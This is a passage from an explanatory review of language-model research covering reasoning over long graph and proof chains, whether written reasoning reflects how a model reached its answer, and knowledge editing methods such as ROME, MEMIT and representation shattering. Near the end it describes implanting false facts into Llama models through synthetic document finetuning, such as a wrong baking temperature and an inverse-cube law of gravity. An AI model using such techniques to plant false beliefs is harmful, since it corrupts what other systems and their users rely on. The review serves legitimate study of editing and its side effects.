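The best tests use models whose training lengths are known. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a small model trained on inputs of four symbols still gave a four-symbol answer when the input had five. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained only on chains of three functions were tested on chains of up to eight. With imitation alone, accuracy on new combinations dropped quickly as the chains got longer, while reinforcement learning raised it by 40 percentage points on average. In *Knowledge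 Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a model trained on two-step questions by reinforcement learning scored 90.7 per cent on three-step questions and 88.0 per cent on five-step ones. Park and colleagues also found that models trained by reinforcement learning could solve arithmetic puzzles with more numbers than in training. With six numbers, however, the models solved only about 40 per cent of puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each.

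Outsiders don't know what lengths commercial models were trained on, so when a model fails, they can see its limit but can't tell the cause. The Tower of Hanoi became a test case. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight or nine disks, which take at least 255 and 511 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, replied that listing moves is a poor measure of reasoning, since models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 could write a correct program for 15 disks. Some models can also carry out many steps themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps of a simple task in one turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

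Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested models on graphs listed in the prompt. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search ahead to find the right first move. The accuracy of R1 and o3-mini fell abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and the models rarely ran out of tokens. In one large real-world knowledge graph, about 99 per cent of searches need less lookahead than that. When they put the same problems into ordinary sentences, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of only 16 to 32. About half of the mathematical proofs they examined have more than 16 lines.

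The models also failed on long chains with no branches, which seems to support the prediction, but they were almost perfect when the prompt listed the links in the right order. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a link in the prompt. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right link in a long, shuffled list, which Khona's single-graph models never had to do.

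Newer models are better at this. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0 per cent on graph searches in prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report that most of sixteen open models could follow logical chains of 128 steps, but this result is weaker than it looks because the correct answer was always "True" and the models without special training in reasoning almost never detected a premise that contradicted the chain.

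In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used small transformers to study why searching a graph in the prompt is hard. They found that the models keep a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither bigger models nor written search steps solved the problem. However, the models were very small, and Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger ones might do better.

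Writing out steps can make a model worse at longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge logical statements, either directly or after writing a proof, and tested them on statements that needed longer proofs. Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a narrow set of problems with very long proofs, direct answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate. A common failure was that the model never finished its proof.

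### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

In the graph task, the written steps are part of the computation because the model uses the node it has just written to choose the next one. Changing that node can therefore change the rest of the path. But the path does not show how the model chose each node. The one-layer version scored only the next node, though its path might suggest to a reader that it had compared whole routes.

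The task is also designed so that every written token is a state of the problem, unlike in ordinary language. Even in other artificial tasks, the steps can be misleading. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes transformers trained to solve mazes after writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), such models remained accurate even when all the search steps in their training data were replaced with incorrect ones. Tong and colleagues likewise found that models could reach the right verdict after writing an invalid proof.

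The steps that help a model most may also not be the clearest to a reader. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), transformers were trained to find shortest paths in graphs, some on efficient worked solutions and others on inefficient ones about 75 per cent longer. Only those trained on the inefficient solutions generalized reliably to new graphs.

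Khona and colleagues' study explains how written steps can help, but it does not show that a language model's written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. One way to test whether a model relies on a step is to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

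## Why does changing one fact in a model damage others?

Facts go out of date, and retraining a large language model to correct a few of them is expensive. Knowledge editing instead modifies a trained model's weights directly to change a chosen fact, ideally without affecting anything else. Researchers had found that editing also made models worse at recalling unrelated facts and at reasoning, but the cause was unclear.

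Nishi and colleagues studied small transformers trained on an invented set of facts. They edited one fact at a time and compared the network's internal geometry before and after. They propose that a model represents related entities in an orderly shape, and that editing one fact distorts the whole shape. They call this distortion representation shattering. According to the paper's contribution note, Nishi, Lubana and Tanaka proposed this hypothesis, Nishi led the experiments on the invented facts, and Khona gave input on the experimental setup.

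### How to overwrite a fact

Most of the experiments use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that stands for a subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives a value, a vector that carries information about that subject. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the goal is to make a model name England, not France, as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. ROME does this in three steps:

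1. Run the network on the subject in many contexts and average the vectors that reach the matrix. The average is the key, *k*.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model answer "England", with a penalty for changing other outputs about Macron.
3. Change the matrix so that *k* now gives *v*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where *C* describes how the keys of ordinary inputs are distributed, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means, so it can only push values in a single direction, *v* − *Wk*. But it pushes the values of other subjects too. A subject with key *q* receives this share of the push:

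(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and Macron's key is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change meant for Macron. Gupta et al. (2025), in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, found that the subject vectors real models use to recall facts are also far from perpendicular, so editing one fact may disturb related ones.

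ROME was designed for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so changing Seattle's landmark does not change which city the Space Needle is in. Later methods build on it. MEMIT changes several layers together and, according to *NAMET* (2025), can edit 10,000 facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the change to directions that the keys of other known facts do not use. PMET accounts for the attention layers when calculating the change to the feed-forward weights.

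### Three circles of facts

Nishi and colleagues invented a world of 2,048 entities and arranged them in three circles, each containing all the entities in a different random order. In each circle, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away, clockwise and anticlockwise. For example, if A, B and C are consecutive entities going clockwise, C is two places clockwise from A. The three circles give 24 relations and 49,152 facts. The team trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, with one or two relations between each entity and the next.

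The team tested direct recall and two kinds of inference. The first required the model to infer inverse facts. If B is one place clockwise from A, then A is one place anticlockwise from B, and for many such pairs the team left one of the two facts out of training. The second required the model to apply two relations in a row, in combinations absent from training. Before any editing, the model scored 94 to 99 per cent on recall and inverse facts and 79 to 94 per cent on two-step facts, depending on the circle.

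The model had therefore learned the circles and not just a list of facts. Its vectors were further evidence of this, since for any given relation, the vectors for the entities lay in a ring, in the order of the relevant circle. Large models contain similar rings. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the vectors for the months form one ring and those for the days of the week form another.

### What one edit does

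Some edits corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly. Others replaced a correct answer with a false one, between one and four places from the truth. With ROME, correcting a single mistake lowered recall in the edited circle by about 22 percentage points on average. Inserting a false fact lowered recall by 1.5 points when the new answer was one place away, 67 points at two places and 78 at four. Accuracy on inverse facts fell by about the same amounts, and accuracy on two-step facts fell slightly more.

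Some of this could be legitimate, because it is often unclear what else should change when a fact does. If an editor makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan, the model might or might not be right to move Miller to the Chicago Bulls too. In the invented world, moving an entity should change some facts about its neighbours. But the three circles are independent, so an edit in one gives no reason to change an answer in another. The team used facts from a second circle to help the editing method limit its side effects and kept the third out of the process. The third circle still lost almost exactly as much accuracy as the edited one, which is the best evidence that the edits did real damage.

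The newer methods did less. The table gives the average recall lost in the third circle, in percentage points.

| Method | Correcting a mistake | False by 1 place | False by 2 | False by 3 | False by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

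People who edit real models mostly want to correct mistakes, and the improvement is large for those edits. But a circle contains 16,384 facts, so PMET's 2-point loss amounts to breaking about 330 of them to repair one fact elsewhere. The network also has very little room, since it has to represent all 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers. Larger models have more room and generally withstand edits better.

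### Measuring the distortion

To put a number on shattering, the team measured the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities, before the edit (the table of distances D₀) and after it (D\*). The measure is

R(D\*) = ‖D\* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Take three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and let an edit move the last one to 5. The three distances change from 1, 2 and 1 to 1, 5 and 4. Counting each pair once, which does not affect the ratio, the squared changes add up to 0 + 9 + 9 = 18 and the squared original distances to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. R is therefore √(18/6), or about 1.73.

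For edits that corrected mistakes, differences in R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

However, the measure is flawed because it mixes scale with shape. R is 1 if the three points move to 0, 2 and 4, which doubles every distance but keeps the shape, and it is also 1 if all three collapse onto one spot, which destroys the shape. A large R always involves a change of scale. With ROME, the average R in the edited circle was 1.8 when the false answer was one place away and 21.9 when it was two places away. An R of 21.9 means that the distances became at least 20.9 times as large overall, but it is little help in judging how much of the ring's order survived. Dividing each table of distances by its own norm before comparing them would remove the effect of scale.

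Plots of the vectors show the ring breaking up after the most damaging edits. The clearest plots should be read with some caution, because the team used the edited model's answers to choose which points to include, so a loss of accuracy can itself change the plot. In plots made without this selection, the ring still flattens and its points clump together.

The hypothesis also predicts that R rises with the distance between the old answer and the new one. ROME's results fit this prediction, but those of the other methods fit less well. In the third circle, MEMIT's average R was 7.5, 8.4 and 7.7 for answers two, three and four places away, AlphaEdit's was 6.9, 7.6 and 7.0, and PMET's was 6.1, 5.8 and 6.3. Accuracy kept falling as the distance grew. R values also can't be compared directly across methods, since MEMIT lost 70 points of accuracy with an R of 7.7, while ROME lost 67 with an R of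 21.9.

With ROME, moving an answer two places did about forty times as much damage as moving it one, which is also hard to explain by distance alone. On a smooth, evenly spaced ring of 2,048 points, two places is only a third of a degree, so the damage should perhaps double.

Nishi and colleagues do not claim a formal proof that the distortion causes the loss of accuracy. Both could result from the size of the weight change. ROME searches for a new value until the model gives the desired answer, so a more difficult edit may produce a larger weight change, which would both distort the geometry and make other answers less accurate. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing edits of equal size, or by restoring the ring after an edit and checking whether accuracy recovers.

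Other work connects side effects to geometry. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that an edit's effects may spread furthest when the subject is linked to many objects. It also reports that facts are more easily disturbed when their representations become distorted or when their relations have similar vectors. Nishi and colleagues describe shattering as a "practical warning signal for risky edits", but R can only be calculated after the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, aim to give the warning earlier. They use the activity of one intermediate layer to estimate how entangled two facts are, and so where an edit's side effects may occur.

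### Months and cities in language models

To test whether shattering also happens in language models, the team edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. The correct answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September. The team changed it to August in one version of the model, July in another and June in a third. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false facts into each version in batches of four, with one fact for each combination of a month and a gap of eight, nine or ten months.

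The ring of months became more distorted the further the false answers were from the truth. Llama's score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, also fell gradually. The ring broke up similarly in Mamba 2.8B, but the team could not give that model the test because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

These results show that the problem is not limited to tiny transformers, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Few questions on a general test depend on the order of the months, so the broken ring cannot by itself explain the lower scores. The edits must have disturbed something more general, and the broken ring may be only the most visible sign of that damage.

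The team also tried facts that form a tree instead of a ring. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, an older model, so that it placed each of 25 European cities in a different country. The model's vectors for the countries did not form a recognizable tree, but some lay closer together than others. Spain was closer to France than the United Kingdom was, and moving Paris to the United Kingdom distorted the vectors more than moving it to Spain. Across the 25 cities, R was on average 15 per cent higher for the farthest new country than for the nearest. The direction of the effect fits the hypothesis, but the effect is small compared with the one in the invented world, and the team calls these results preliminary.

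### Alternatives to overwriting

ROME and its successors find the part of the network that seems to store a fact and overwrite it there. Nishi and colleagues argue that this approach may be fundamentally wrong, because a fact does not have its own place in the network. A model compresses many facts into the same weights and arranges related entities in shared shapes that help it combine facts. A local change to the weights can therefore distort the shape for facts that the edit was not meant to change.

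Overwriting can also be superficial. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, describe edits that look successful until a different query brings back the original fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) uses negated and true-or-false questions to check whether edits rely on a shortcut instead of the fact's meaning. It concludes that current methods do not rule out such shortcuts.

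Nishi and colleagues name three more promising approaches. One is retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant text for each question and adds it to the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot damage stored facts, but the old fact also stays in the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something similar by stating false facts in Llama's instructions. The model used these facts in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. A true update might hold up better, since true facts are harder to argue against.

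Another approach, lifelong editing, aims to keep a model up to date through a long series of edits. The 2025 paper *MEMOIR* suggests that models forget because each edit overwrites earlier ones. Its method leaves the original weights unchanged and writes the edits into a separate matrix, initially filled with zeros. It was tested on up to 3,000 consecutive edits. However, the matrix still adds its output to the network's ordinary vectors, so protecting the weights does not guarantee that edits preserve the geometry of those vectors.

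The last approach, synthetic document finetuning, trains the target model on thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that a language model has written as if the new fact were true. To compare this with AlphaEdit and prompting, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They checked whether the model applied the fact when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, whether it defended the fact in a debate, and whether it represented the fact internally as it represents true ones.

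Models trained on documents usually passed these tests, while those edited with AlphaEdit did poorly. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged AlphaEdit because it accepts only single-sentence facts and the researchers had to break up long descriptions to use it. Training on documents was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text.

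The false law of gravity even changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A good edit should spread like this to facts that depend on the changed one. But the tests measure how deeply a model absorbs the new fact, not what happens to unrelated facts. There is some sign of side effects, since the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers marked the invented documents and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. A test like the one on the third circle would show whether the method also leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

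### Text that seems forgotten

Removing knowledge is harder to check than replacing it, because a model that no longer produces a text may still contain it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied complex passages that appeared only once in the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the changes needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the original. The models never memorized most passages. For those they did memorize, the count fluctuated as training continued but showed no overall trend, and some passages that a model had failed to reproduce reappeared thousands of training steps later, without further training on them. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring passages back. A single failed prompt therefore doesn't show that a model has lost private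 or dangerous information. Duan and colleagues propose also checking the model's loss on the text, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, because a hidden memory can leave the loss unusually low even when the model's output is wrong.
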